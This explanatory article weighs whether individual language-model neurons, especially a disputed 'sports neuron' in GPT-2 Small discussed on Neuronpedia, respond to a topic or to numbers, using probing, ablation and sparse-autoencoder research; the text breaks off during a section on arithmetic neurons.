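# Do language-model neurons respond to topics such as sports, or to the numbers in the text?

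## The disputed sports neuron, and what a neuron can respond to

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-2 predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Much of the arithmetic behind each prediction happens in small units called neurons. GPT-2 Small, the smallest version, has about 37,000 of them, and each produces a single value at every point in the text. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such models, try to work out what makes a given neuron's value large. They usually start by running a lot of text through the model and reading the passages where the value was highest. For some neurons, those passages are mostly sports writing. But sports writing is full of scores, dates and statistics, so researchers can't tell from these passages alone whether the neuron responds to the sport or to the numbers.

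On Neuronpedia, a public website where people look up and discuss neurons, one commenter thought a neuron was "likely yet another sports neuron" but found its other texts "a real head-scratcher". Another comment, apparently a reply, agreed that the texts that activated the neuron most strongly looked sports-related. But all the texts seemed to contain a number, even the weaker ones unrelated to sport, such as a sentence saying Los Angeles had cut its ozone levels by more than one-third in 15 years. The commenter suggested that this was perhaps a "words around numbers" neuron, and that sports writing just happens to use numbers in this way more often.

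The exchange consists of only these two comments, and neither commenter reported a test. A copy of the comment list from May 2024 has no commenters' names and does not link either remark to a particular neuron, so it is only a fair guess that both people were looking at the same one. It is also a guess that the numbers comment came second. It appears above the sports comment, and the list seems to put the newest comments first, since elsewhere a correction appears above the remark it corrects. The numbers comment also begins with "ah right", as a reply to the sports comment would.

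The site, Neuronpedia, began in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on GPT-2 Small's neurons, according to its founder, Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*. Some of its data and code came from OpenAI, whose researchers had used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, that these explanations were imperfect. The rest of the data came from Neuroscope, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's catalogue of the texts that most activate each neuron. Lin made a game in which players looked at a neuron's strongest texts and proposed an explanation, which a language model then scored. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and by Lin's count half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. He closed the game in early 2024 and refocused the site on research tools.

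The labels from those days are still online, and they often disagree. On Neuronpedia's page for neuron 81 in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, a user's label is "information about the age of athletes", while GPT-4-turbo's is "numbers and ages in various contexts". This is the same disagreement as in the comments, but here we know which neuron it is about.

### From text to activation

GPT-2 processes text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words, groups of digits or punctuation marks. The sentence "The Lakers won 112-98 on Tuesday" becomes roughly *The*, *Lakers*, *won*, *112*, *-*, *98*, *on*, *Tuesday*. The score is three tokens, and a neuron takes a separate value at each one.

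GPT-2 Small represents each token as a vector, a list of 768 numbers. At first, the vector holds little more than the token's identity and its position in the text. Each of the model's twelve layers then adds to the vector in two steps. The attention step brings in information from other positions. McCormick (2025) follows a sentence about baseball through GPT-2 Small, where later tokens receive information from earlier ones in this step. The feed-forward step, which contains the layer's 3,072 neurons, then works on each position separately.

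Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, define a neuron as a single unit that takes in inputs from several other units and puts out one value. For a neuron in GPT-2's feed-forward step, the value at a given token is

activation = f(w · h + b)

Here h is the token's vector after the attention step, rescaled to a standard size. The neuron's weights, w, are another list of 768 numbers, which are learned in training and then stay the same for every text. The dot product w · h is calculated by multiplying each entry of w by the matching entry of h and adding up the products. It is large when h points in the direction of w. The bias, b, is another fixed number, which shifts the point at which the neuron becomes active. The sum w · h + b is called the pre-activation.

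The function f turns the pre-activation into the activation. In GPT-2, f is GELU, which multiplies its input by the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below that input. It leaves positive values almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. For example, 5 becomes 5.00, 2 becomes 1.95, −1 becomes −0.16 and −4 becomes 0.00. So a neuron has something like a soft threshold.

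The formula shows that the neuron can respond only to information in h. If earlier steps have left traces of both "this is about basketball" and "a number came just before" in that vector, w can pick up either trace or both. A neuron can therefore respond to a topic even at a token such as *the*, which has no topic of its own. Such a neuron need not be deep in the model. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) identifies neurons in GPT-2 Small's first layer that depend on the surrounding text, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

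### What "words around numbers" can mean

In GPT-style models, attention at a given token draws only on that token and the ones before it. In the Lakers sentence, the vector at *won* is therefore the same whether the sentence continues with "112-98" or "easily", so no neuron at *won* can respond to the score.

A neuron therefore cannot respond to numbers on both sides of a word, although the phrase "words around numbers" suggests that it does. The phrase covers three different claims, each of which predicts activity at different tokens.

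One possibility is that the neuron responds when the current token is a number. It would then be active on scores such as *112* and *98* and inactive on the words between them.

A neuron can also respond to a number that came earlier in the text. Its activity then falls on what follows the number, such as *on* and *Tuesday* in the Lakers sentence or *years* in "15 years". In the same list of comments on Neuronpedia, one person described a neuron as firing on measurements. According to the correction above that comment, the neuron fires on units and descriptions, such as "long", "high" and "metres", and not on the "120". In a phrase such as "120 metres long", those words come after the figure, so the corrected reading would fit a neuron that responds to an earlier number, but it would fit a neuron for words about size equally well. The commenter also noticed that the neuron's output favours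 "diameter", "radius" and "circumference" as next words, none of which is a unit of measurement.

The remaining claim is that a number is likely to come next. A number is likely after "won" in a match report, or after "by more than" in almost any text, and the model can detect this before the number appears. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) reports similar neurons in GPT-2, which predict that the next token will, or will not, belong to a particular set. A neuron that predicts numerals would be of this kind, and it could be most active on words with no digits nearby.

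The ozone sentence, which contains the figures "one-third" and "15", fits all three claims. Activity on *15* would support the first claim, activity on *years* the second and activity on *than* the third, but the commenter did not report which token was active. "One-third" is a quantity written without digits, so it should activate a neuron that responds to quantities but not one that responds to numerals as characters. Some tokens also fit several descriptions. The hyphen in "112-98" comes right after a number, at a point where another number is almost certain to follow.

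### Neurons with several meanings, and features that are not neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. As far as anyone can tell, cats and cars have nothing in common that would explain this; training just attached both to the same neuron. A neuron that responds to only one thing is called monosemantic.

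Neurons in GPT-2 commonly respond to several unrelated things. GPT-5's label for the first neuron in the model, number 0 in layer 0, covers mentions of one NBA player with his stat lines, runs of repeated numerals, and patterns like those in ASCII art. GPT-4-turbo's label for the same neuron on Neuronpedia is words for personal names or locations. Either label may be wrong, but if GPT-5's is roughly right, the neuron responds to both sport and numerals, and its response to one doesn't explain its response to the other.

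Some neurons are easier to interpret than this. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting values, and correlated the activity of every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens. Between 1 and 5 per cent of neurons had counterparts in the other models that were consistently active on the same inputs, and these neurons usually had a clear interpretation. Most neurons are outside this group, so a puzzling sports neuron may not have a simple interpretation.

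One common explanation for polysemantic neurons is that a model has many more properties of text to keep track of than it has neurons, so it represents a property as a direction in the vector, spread over many units, and any one unit takes part in several properties. Researchers have tried to recover the directions with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, separate network that learns to re-describe the first one's activity. It takes in a vector x from the model and computes a much longer list of values a, then tries to rebuild x from that list:

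a = ReLU(W₁x + c₁), and x̂ = W₂a + c₂

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and c₁ and c₂ are biases. Training pushes the reconstruction x̂ towards x and penalises active entries of a, so that only a few are active at any one token. Each entry of a is a sparse-autoencoder feature. One sparse autoencoder on Neuronpedia represents the vectors entering layer 6 of GPT-2 Small with 24,576 features, 32 for every entry in the original vector. GPT-3.5-turbo labelled one of these features "references to different kinds of sports". A feature two layers later has the label "numerical values or numerical references" on Neuronpedia.

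If the labels are right, the autoencoders seem to have separate features for sports and numbers. This doesn't show what the neuron responds to, because a feature is a unit of the autoencoder, and GPT-2 runs without the autoencoder. The neuron's weights may line up with a sports direction, a number direction, a mix of the two, or something else.

Features are cleaner than neurons, but the difference is one of degree. *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions*, a post by Neuronpedia's maker, describes a search of GPT-2 Small for the colour red. The search found a feature whose top texts all used "red" as a colour, and which was still weakly active on "crimson". The only neurons it found were general colour neurons. On a passage about the *Odyssey*, the most active token matched in all 25 of the top features and in four of the top 25 neurons. These are one enthusiast's spot checks, with a loose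 standard for a match. The gap was also smaller in the middle of the model, from layer 6 to layer 9, where neurons did fairly well compared with features.

### The rival accounts of a sports neuron

The formula lets us state exactly what the two commenters disagreed about and what neither considered. Let S be 1 when the vector h carries traces of sports writing and 0 otherwise, and define N the same way for numbers, in whichever of the three senses is at issue. If we ignore everything else in the text, the pre-activation is αS + βN + b, where α and β measure how closely the neuron's weights align with the traces of sports and of numbers. The weights in the table are made up, and the activations are computed from them using GELU.

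| Account | α, β, b | Neither | Sport only | Number only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic alone | 3, 0, −1 | −0.16 | 1.95 | −0.16 | 1.95 |
| Numbers alone | 0, 3, −1 | −0.16 | −0.16 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Numbers within sports | 3, 3, −4 | 0.00 | −0.16 | −0.16 | 1.95 |
| Separate causes | 3, 3, −1 | −0.16 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 5.00 |

On the topic account, the neuron is active in sports writing whether or not there is a number nearby. Anyone who holds this view has to specify how broad the topic is. Users on Neuronpedia labelled neuron 2478 in layer 6 "Games and recreational activities" and listed basketball, tennis, poker, chess, songs and C++ among its texts, a range much broader than sport. GPT-4-turbo's label for the same neuron mentions numbers and punctuation first.

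If a neuron responds to numbers whatever the subject, a share price should activate it as well as a score does. Neuron 1477, also in layer 6, may be such a neuron. Its labels on Neuronpedia include "numeric strings ending in %" and "numbers after the decimal point", though another label mentions only statistics about deaths and weapons.

A neuron for numbers within sports responds only when the text is about sports and contains numbers. It would be active on the score of a match, but not on a share price or a paragraph about a striker's temper. "Information about the age of athletes" is a label of this type. If topic and numbers are separate causes, either is enough to activate the neuron, and the two together give the strongest response. Such a neuron is polysemantic if the two causes are unrelated. In the table, these last two accounts have the same α and β and differ only in the bias,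 which determines whether both conditions are needed or either is enough.

In every row, the last column has the highest value or ties for it. Under any of the four accounts, then, the texts that activate a neuron most strongly could all be sports reports full of numbers, which is one reason lists of such texts mislead. Distinguishing the accounts requires texts that vary sport and numbers separately. Real weights will also be less tidy than these. A neuron with α = 3 and β = 1 would respond mainly to sports, with numbers raising its activation a little, and there may be no more precise way to describe it.

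The table leaves out the possibility that the neuron responds to a third property that often occurs with both sports writing and numbers. One of the labels that users wrote on Neuronpedia for neuron 387 in layer 6 is "Number that is smaller than the previous one". American sportswriters usually put the winner's score first, as in "112-98", so the second number is smaller. If the neuron responded to descending pairs, its top texts would be full of game results, even though it was responding to neither sport nor numbers in general. The other labels for that neuron are about scores and team names, and about phrases that identify what something is.

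The third property can also be format or style. For neuron 140, one user proposed the word "by" when it introduces the author of a sports recap, another proposed the titles of NBA match-ups, and GPT-4-turbo produced the label "numbers and sports-related terms". None of the labels on Neuronpedia's pages for neurons 140, 81 and 387 has a score, so all of them are proposals. For another neuron, the suggestions on Neuronpedia range from "sports statistics" to the code of a sports-themed website.

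Sparse-autoencoder features can be ambiguous in the same way. One feature on Neuronpedia has labels that describe the actions and events of a sports match, which a user narrowed to people playing football. Its page lists "midfield" among the next tokens it makes more likely, but "defences", "whilst", "centre" and "defence" all rank higher, while "honor", "CNN", "GOP" and "Amtrak" become less likely. The feature may respond to football and promote British spelling because most of the match reports came from Britain. It may equally respond to British prose about physical action, with football as the most common case.

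The ozone sentence is useful evidence, though weaker than the commenter hoped. It is not about sport, so if the neuron was clearly active there, it cannot be responding only to sport or only to numbers in sports texts. A response to numbers in general would explain the activity, but not by itself why sports texts ranked highest. The commenter's explanation was that sport uses numbers in this particular way more often. Separate responses to sport and to numbers would explain both facts without another assumption. A third property that nobody in the exchange mentioned might also explain both. The sentence describes a change measured over a period of years, as sportswriters often do when, for example, a team wins its first title in 15 years.

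## Neurons reported to respond to topics

The topic account is only right if language models can have neurons that respond to the subject of a text. This is plausible, because researchers have reported neurons that respond to French, computer code, medical writing and particular sports. But most of them compared one category of text with others, and such categories can differ in how many numbers they contain as well as in subject. We therefore need to check whether numbers could explain each result.

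### Languages, code and patents

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used probes to search for neurons that respond to topics. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of a text, such as its language, from the activity inside a model. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so we can't tell from a good score which neurons mattered. Gurnee and colleagues limited each probe to k neurons and trained versions with k from 256 down to 1. When k is 1, a high score means that one neuron is enough to separate texts with the property from texts without it.

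To narrow the search, they first took each neuron's average activation on texts with the property, subtracted its average on texts without it, and kept the neurons with the largest differences. They then trained the probes on these neurons and tested them on new examples. The score, F1, combines two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of the texts picked by the probe that really have the property, and recall, R, is the share of the texts with the property that the probe picks:

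F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a sports probe uses one neuron and picks out all 100 match reports in a test set, along with 100 other texts. Its recall is 1, its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than sports, or to several things. A neuron that responds to numbers would produce this pattern if the comparison texts included number-heavy writing on other subjects.

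The team studied seven models from Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI trained on a large text collection called The Pile. The smallest has 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons, and the largest has 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. Three of the team's ten groups of properties concerned whole texts: nine languages in European Parliament proceedings, nine programming languages on GitHub, and nine of The Pile's sources, such as patents, medical abstracts and the Enron e-mails. For these, the probe received each neuron's average activation over the text. A neuron active only on French nouns could also have a high average on French texts, so the team then recorded the best neurons' activations at every token.

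The team reported neurons that are active almost only in one context, such as French text, code in the programming language Go, or documents from the US Patent Office. The Go neuron, number 3108 in layer 6 of the one-billion-parameter model, is active on the word "return" only when the surrounding code is in Go, although many programming languages use that word.

The team then silenced individual context neurons by setting them to zero at every token, and measured the model's loss, which rises as its next-token predictions get worse. Loss rose in the neuron's own context and hardly changed elsewhere. Silencing one neuron raised the loss on French texts by 8 per cent on average in the smallest model, while silencing one in the largest model raised the loss by only 0.2 per cent. The 0.2 per cent figure is probably not for French, since the paper's extra examples from the largest model are neurons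 for document sources, so model size may not be the only reason for the gap.

Numbers probably don't explain the French neuron's response. The parliamentary texts are similar in style and subject across all nine languages, so the French ones are unlikely to contain many more numbers than the German ones. Numbers might explain the patent neuron's response, because patents label the parts of a drawing with numerals, as in "the lever 12". The experiment did not separate the effect of these numerals from that of other typical features of patents.

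These neurons respond to a passage's language or document type, not to its topic in the ordinary sense. A French text or an e-mail can be about football or tax. The results do show that one neuron can respond to a property of a whole passage, as a topic neuron would have to.

Gurnee and colleagues also qualified their claims about these neurons, noting that the French neuron is active on French names in texts that are not in French, and that many of the code neurons are inactive in comments, the notes that programmers leave in their code. In a separate test, a neuron scored above 0.95 as a detector of the titles of scientific papers, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activity. The rest was on section headings, which were too rare among the comparison tokens to lower the score much. A sports neuron could likewise score very well on a probe and still be active mostly on something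 else.

Similar categories may be harder to separate than these examples suggest. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) looked for neurons specific to each of eleven programming languages and English. It tested whether silencing a language's neurons harmed predictions in that language more than in the others. For some languages it did not, and specific neurons were particularly hard to find for C# and Java, which resemble several other languages. In CodeLlama 7B, one of the models tested, only the English neurons passed by a clear margin. This doesn't refute the finding about Go, which came from a different model and method, but it does show that a neuron for one category may well also affect predictions in similar categories.

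### Medical writing and places

A neuron for medical writing is closer to a topic neuron. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, which compared neurons across five models, found one that is active in medical texts such as abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and inactive in other text. Other neurons respond most strongly to places in Canada, in Japan or in Latin America. The study also shows 30 more neurons that are active on particular kinds of text, and many of these neurons respond to anything that isn't in English.

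To decide which neurons had counterparts, the researchers found the highest correlation between each neuron in one model and any neuron in each of the other four, then averaged the four values. From this they subtracted a baseline, which was the same average computed with random mixtures of neurons in place of the other models' neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference was above 0.5. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met this threshold.

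The medical neuron therefore doesn't depend on one model's random starting values. But all five models learned from the same text, and medical abstracts are full of doses, sample sizes and percentages. If the models saw medicine and numbers together in training, all five may have developed a neuron that responds partly to the numbers, so their agreement doesn't show that the neuron responds to medicine alone.

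The study did have a way of comparing explanations. The researchers turned each explanation into a label y, which is 1 at tokens that fit it and 0 at all others, and calculated how much of the variation in the neuron's activation v the label accounts for:

reduction in variance = 1 − [(1 − β) · var(v | y = 0) + β · var(v | y = 1)] / var(v)

β is the share of tokens where y is 1. The result is 1 if the neuron has one fixed value wherever the label applies and another wherever it doesn't, and close to 0 if knowing the label doesn't help predict the neuron's value. The researchers had several hundred such labels, including one for tokens that contain a digit, so the formula can score both "medical text" and "digit" on the same neuron.

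A low score for digits would not show that the medical neuron doesn't respond to numbers. The digit label covers only the current token, or only the previous one when the researchers shifted their labels by one place. A neuron that responds to a number five words back would score low on both versions of the label.

The subject labels were also rough. The researchers used the source of each text within The Pile, plus topics from a statistical model that groups words by how they occur together. They named these topics by hand. A sports topic made this way could contain the usual vocabulary of match reports, including scores. The researchers described this labelling as a best attempt that leaves many interpretable neurons undiscovered.

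The claim that neurons respond to topics is easier to defend for place neurons. They are most active on tokens that refer to the places themselves, and numbers in the text seem unlikely to explain why a neuron would respond more to Japan than to Canada.

### Sports neurons and athletes' names

Gurnee and colleagues also found single neurons that were active on the names of athletes from one sport. They collected 5,000 passages, each ending with the name of an athlete in American football, association football, baseball, basketball or ice hockey. The probes used only the activations at the athlete's surname to distinguish athletes in one sport from those in the other four.

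The team then calculated each neuron's average activation on every token in the vocabulary. Most of these neurons were active on words related to their sport in general, including names, so the team redescribed them as sport neurons. The exception was the hockey neuron, which appeared to be a Canada neuron. The researchers had found it through hockey players' names because so many players have a connection to Canada, which is presumably also why it did well on the probe.

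These neurons probably don't respond to numbers in general, because all the passages mentioned athletes, and a neuron that was active near any number would not have helped to tell basketball from baseball. But they could respond to particular numbers. The passages were up to 128 tokens long, so some may have included scores, and a basketball score such as 112-98 looks different from a baseball score such as 5-3. Attention could have carried that information forward to the surname. The averages over the vocabulary don't rule this out, because words such as "inning" also tend to occur near scores.

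Removing the passage and leaving only the name excludes this. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues did so in *Fact Finding* (2023) while studying how Pythia 2.8B, a model from the same family with 2.8 billion parameters, gets from an athlete's name to the athlete's sport. They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players whose sport the model could already identify correctly. Each prompt began with the same example about golf and then asked for the athlete's sport. Only the name changed between prompts, so a number elsewhere in the prompt could not have distinguished the athletes.

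The Google DeepMind team then also removed the golf example and the question, leaving only a first name, a surname and a marker for the start of the text. A classifier could still identify the sport from the model's activity at the surname with only a small loss of accuracy, so the model's activity responded to sport even in a text without digits.

The model usually can't identify an athlete's sport from a first name or surname alone. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that doesn't suggest that someone called Michael Duncan did. According to the team, the model's first two layers combine the parts of the name at its last token, and the feed-forward steps of the next five layers turn the combination into information about the person. By the end of those layers, the classifier was correct about 90 per cent of the time. A later attention step retrieves this information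 when the model has to name the sport.

Most of the lookup seemed to be spread over many neurons, but neuron 6045 in layer 5 is generally more active on baseball players than on other athletes. If we pick one of each at random, the neuron is more active on the baseball player about 89 per cent of the time. It raises the probability that the model will answer "baseball" and lowers that of "football". When the Google DeepMind team replaced the neuron's activation with its average value, the model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284. Setting the activation to zero instead raised the loss to 0.559.

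The neuron in part amplifies a result that earlier layers have already computed, since its input weights partly line up with the direction for baseball in its output. After the team removed that part of the input, along with two related directions, the neuron still distinguished baseball players from other athletes with a score of 83 per cent, down from 88.7 per cent.

The same neuron was less consistent on ordinary text. In news articles it was active in passages that resembled baseball coverage, and to some extent in passages about other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia it was also active on "External" in the heading "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". The team thought it probably responded to more than baseball but didn't investigate in detail. One reader suggested that "goal" might fit because the neuron counts against American football, and goalkeeping belongs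 to soccer. The athletes' names show that the neuron doesn't need numbers to activate, but not whether numbers raise its activation further. The news articles can't show this either, because they presumably contained scores.

Responding to an athlete's name is different from responding to a passage's topic. A newspaper story about property tax may mention Michael Jordan, and the model may then retrieve "basketball" at his surname. A report on a school basketball match may mention nobody the model learned about in training. A topic neuron should be active through most of the school report, even on words such as "the", and mostly inactive in the tax story. A neuron that retrieves facts about people should be active at "Jordan" and mostly inactive in the school report.

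The disputed neuron on Neuronpedia could be responding to athletes' names. Sports reports are full of names as well as numbers, so a neuron for athletes' names would also have match reports among its highest-activating texts. Testing the neuron on the tax story and the school report would show whether it responds to these names or to sports as a topic.

Facts about the same person also seem to depend on different neurons. The Google DeepMind team silenced neurons one at a time at Michael Jordan's surname and measured the effect on nine facts about him. The neurons that mattered for one fact mostly differed from those that mattered for another. The effects were moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the year he entered the NBA draft (1984) and the year he played at the Olympics (1992). The team suspected this was because both are years. If so, a neuron can be involved with numbers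 even when the only number is in the answer.

A neuron may also respond to the relation between two things. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for neurons used for one type of fact, regardless of the fact's subject. Silencing more of the neurons for a relation made the model get more facts of that type wrong. Some neurons were used for several relations, however, and silencing them could improve the model's output on other relations. A neuron for the relation between players and their teams would be active in a lot of sports writing, even though it would not be responding to sports as a topic.

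Other researchers have started from a neuron's effect on the output. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) identified a "dog" neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and fixed its activation at 145. In the sample answers to a question about the model's favourite animal, the modified model always chose dogs, whereas the original's choices included elephants, cats and sloths. Changing a single neuron can thus change the subject of a model's answers. But fixing the activation overrides the neuron's normal response to the text, so the experiment doesn't show which texts activate it. Researchers also found a sports neuron from GPT-2's weights, but that finding doesn't show which texts activate the neuron either.

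### Silencing whole sets of neurons

Larger models have so many neurons that silencing one may change very little, so much of the work from 2025 and 2026 silences whole sets. The choice of set then matters a great deal. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) ranked neurons by average activation. Silencing the top 1 per cent reduced medical performance by 20 per cent, and silencing the top 5 per cent reduced it by 62.6 per cent. But a neuron that is highly active on every kind of text would also rank near the top, and silencing it would harm performance in other domains as well as medicine.

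*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) found that, in seven models, silencing the neurons that contributed most to a task made accuracy on it collapse, while silencing the same number of random neurons did not. Some of the influential neurons were the same across all seven tasks. When these were excluded, silencing the remaining influential neurons for a task damaged only that task. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern for cognitive domains, which are kinds of mental task, not subjects of text. Silencing a domain's top 0.1 per cent of neurons lowered accuracy much more in that domain than in the others.

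These comparisons make general damage to the model a less likely explanation, but they don't rule out that the neurons respond to numbers. Statutes have numbered sections, and judgments are full of dates and sums of money. If some of the "legal" neurons respond to these numbers, silencing them will lower the score on legal questions just as it would if they responded to law.

Researchers can separate a topic from a property that overlaps with it if they know which property to look for. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) did this for culture and language, which usually appear together. The researchers identified neurons for each and then separated the two groups. On average, 56.7 per cent of the culture neurons were "pure", which the researchers took to mean at least partly independent of language. Researchers could do the same for sport by identifying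 the neurons for sports writing and those for numbers, then checking which belong only to the first group.

Nordfors (2026) makes the most direct claim about topics. In *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, he argues that a model stores general patterns, such as the tipping point, separately from the subjects in which they occur. He gave short texts to Qwen3.8-27B, a model with about 1.1 million neurons, and asked it to name the pattern and subject area of each. One text described an ecosystem that collapses once the stress on it passes a critical level.

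The unmodified model identified the pattern as a critical transition and the subject as ecosystem resilience. When Nordfors silenced the neurons for ecology, the model still identified a critical phenomenon but output biophysics as the subject. When he instead silenced the neurons for the tipping point, the model no longer identified the pattern, but the subject was still roughly right. A second text, about a deadlocked legislature, gave a similar result. When he silenced the neurons for politics, the model output the physics of glass as the subject.

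Each set contained between 40,000 and 53,000 neurons, about 4 per cent of the model. For comparison, Nordfors silenced random sets with at least as many neurons in every layer, and the answers kept the same pattern and subject. Neither text contains a digit, so the model can't have used numerals to recognise ecology or politics.

The paper's conclusions go further than its evidence. Nordfors shows the effect of silencing a topic's neurons on only these two texts, and sport is not one of the topics. He wrote the texts for the test and chose which cases to show. Silencing a pattern's neurons removed the pattern in most of the texts he tried, but it left the subject intact less often. He published the sets of neurons but not the method that produced them, so others can't check whether the texts used to find a topic's neurons also differed in how many numbers they contained.

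Some of the answers also suggest that silencing did more than remove one item. When Nordfors silenced the tipping-point neurons, the model's answer gave the subject of the first text as "Ecological Nonsense" and stated that the text's terms did not exist in real ecology. He counts this as keeping the topic. When he silenced the ecology neurons, the answer still mentioned the words "species" and "ecologists" but treated them as stand-ins for physics terms. The text about the legislature compares it to a pile of grains that can pour or lock, so a physics reading was possible even with no neurons silenced.

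Even if the result holds up, it applies to sets of neurons, not single neurons. Nordfors reports that very few neurons serve only one pattern or topic, and that the sets overlap. He singles out neuron 13,501 in layer 22 as unusually specialised. It responds mainly to the tipping point, but also somewhat to ecology, thermodynamics and collective behaviour, subjects where tipping points often come up. A neuron in a sports set could similarly respond mainly to numbers, and somewhat to sports because numbers often come up there.

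## Neurons reported to respond to numbers

Researchers have reported neurons that respond to numbers in translation models, in GPT-2 and in much larger models, so it is as plausible that the disputed sports neuron responds to numbers as that it responds to sports. But a neuron can respond to numbers in several ways, and one that responds in one way may not respond in any of the others. The table shows which parts of the sentence "The Lakers trailed by a dozen but won 112-98 on Tuesday" would activate a neuron with each kind of response.

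| What the neuron responds to | Where it would be active |
|---|---|
| Numerals | *112* and *98* |
| Certain values, such as numbers ending in 8 | *98* |
| Quantities in any form | *dozen*, *112* and *98* |
| Text with many numbers | Most tokens, even *on*, if the passage so far is full of numbers |
| A number that is likely to come next | *by*, *won* and the hyphen |

A neuron that responds to the words around numbers would most likely be responding to text with many numbers or to places where a number is expected, but most published evidence is about numerals and their values.

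### Numerals and their values

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) reports an early example, neuron 1590 in an English-to-French translation model trained on United Nations documents. The neuron's top ten words were 50, 10, 51, 61, 47, 37, 48, 33, 43 and 49. The model was an LSTM, an older design that processes a sentence word by word, and a "neuron" here is one entry in the vector it computes for each word. The model processed each sentence in both directions, so its neurons, unlike GPT-2's, could respond to later words.

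To find neurons linked to a property, the team labelled each word with that property, such as its part of speech, and trained a probe to predict the label. The probe gave every neuron a weight for every label. A penalty pushed most weights towards zero, so the neurons with the largest weights, positive or negative, contributed most to the probe's predictions. The team then listed the words that most activated some of these neurons. They presumably found neuron 1590 this way, and they labelled it "cardinality".

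All ten words on the list are numbers, which is good evidence that numerals activate the neuron. But all ten have two digits, so we can't tell from the list whether "7", "2015" or "seventeen" would activate it too. A short list can also leave out other kinds of words that activate a neuron. The team labelled another neuron in the same model "month", but only nine of its top ten words were months. The other was "presidential".

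Later work found neurons that respond to some numbers much more than others. Teplica (2023), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Counting in Distil-GPT2*, studied a six-layer relative of GPT-2 as it continued sequences such as "147 148 149 150". He silenced its neurons one at a time and examined the 0.5 per cent or so that mattered most. In about a third of these, activation depended mainly on the number's last digit. Neuron 413 in layer 1, for example, was much more active on numbers ending in 1. In roughly another third, activation changed slowly, and often irregularly, as the numbers increased. One such neuron was active mostly on numbers below 30 and between 90 and 140.

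Some patterns were hard to see by eye. Teplica used a Fourier transform, which breaks a curve down into regular waves, and found that one neuron with seemingly messy activity combined a cycle of 10 with a cycle of about 26. People would be unlikely to guess this from a list of the neuron's top texts.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found similar neurons in the first layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B. They gave the model single numbers from 0 to 300 and recorded the neurons that mattered most for arithmetic. One was active on numbers near 17 or 170, another on numbers above 100, and another on numbers ending in 8.

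Neurons like these could easily be mistaken for sports neurons. NBA teams usually score more than 100 points, so many of the highest-activating texts for a neuron that responds to numbers above 100 might be about basketball. The neuron would be inactive on a football score of 2-1, which would strengthen that impression. A neuron for numbers ending in 1 should be more active on a score of 101-91 than on 112-98, if it behaves the same way in sports reports as in bare sequences.

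### Numbers written as words

The ozone sentence includes "one-third", so it matters whether neurons respond to written-out numbers as they do to numerals. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested this in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, using 17 models with 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their prompts were "The number is" followed by a number from 1 to 40, written as a numeral or as a word. A neuron's tuning curve plots its activation against the number. Some curves rise or fall steadily, while others peak at a middle value.

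Every model had neurons whose activation closely followed the size of the number. Across the models, the best neuron's activation had a correlation of between 0.68 and 0.98 with the number, on examples that the researchers had not used to choose it. When they ranked neurons by how well a straight line fitted the curve of activation against the number, they found only steady curves. When they used a ranking that allowed for bends, they also found neurons with peaked curves in every model.

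For the peaked neurons, Wu and colleagues correlated the curve for numerals with the curve for words. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two curves had the same shape. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the average correlation was between 0.59 and 0.70, but it was already 0.30 to 0.51 for neurons picked at random. In the Qwen models, the average ranged from 0.01 to 0.64 and was mostly lower than in the other families. A few neurons had much higher correlations than average. Wu and colleagues show one in Llama 3.1 8B that peaks near 18, and its curves for numerals ("18") and words ("eighteen") nearly coincide.

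So some neurons respond partly to the quantity and partly to how it is written. But Wu and colleagues compared numbers only with other numbers. A neuron that is more active on 18 than on 35 might be even more active on "goalkeeper", and their prompts would not show this. The prompts also didn't include fractions or words such as "dozen" and "twice", so they don't show how a neuron would respond to "one-third".

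### Neurons in arithmetic

The most detailed evidence about number neurons comes from arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues gave four models prompts such as "226 - 68 =", which Llama 3 8B splits into four tokens ("226", "-", "68" and "="). To find which neurons affected the answer, they replaced one neuron's activation with its value from a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed.

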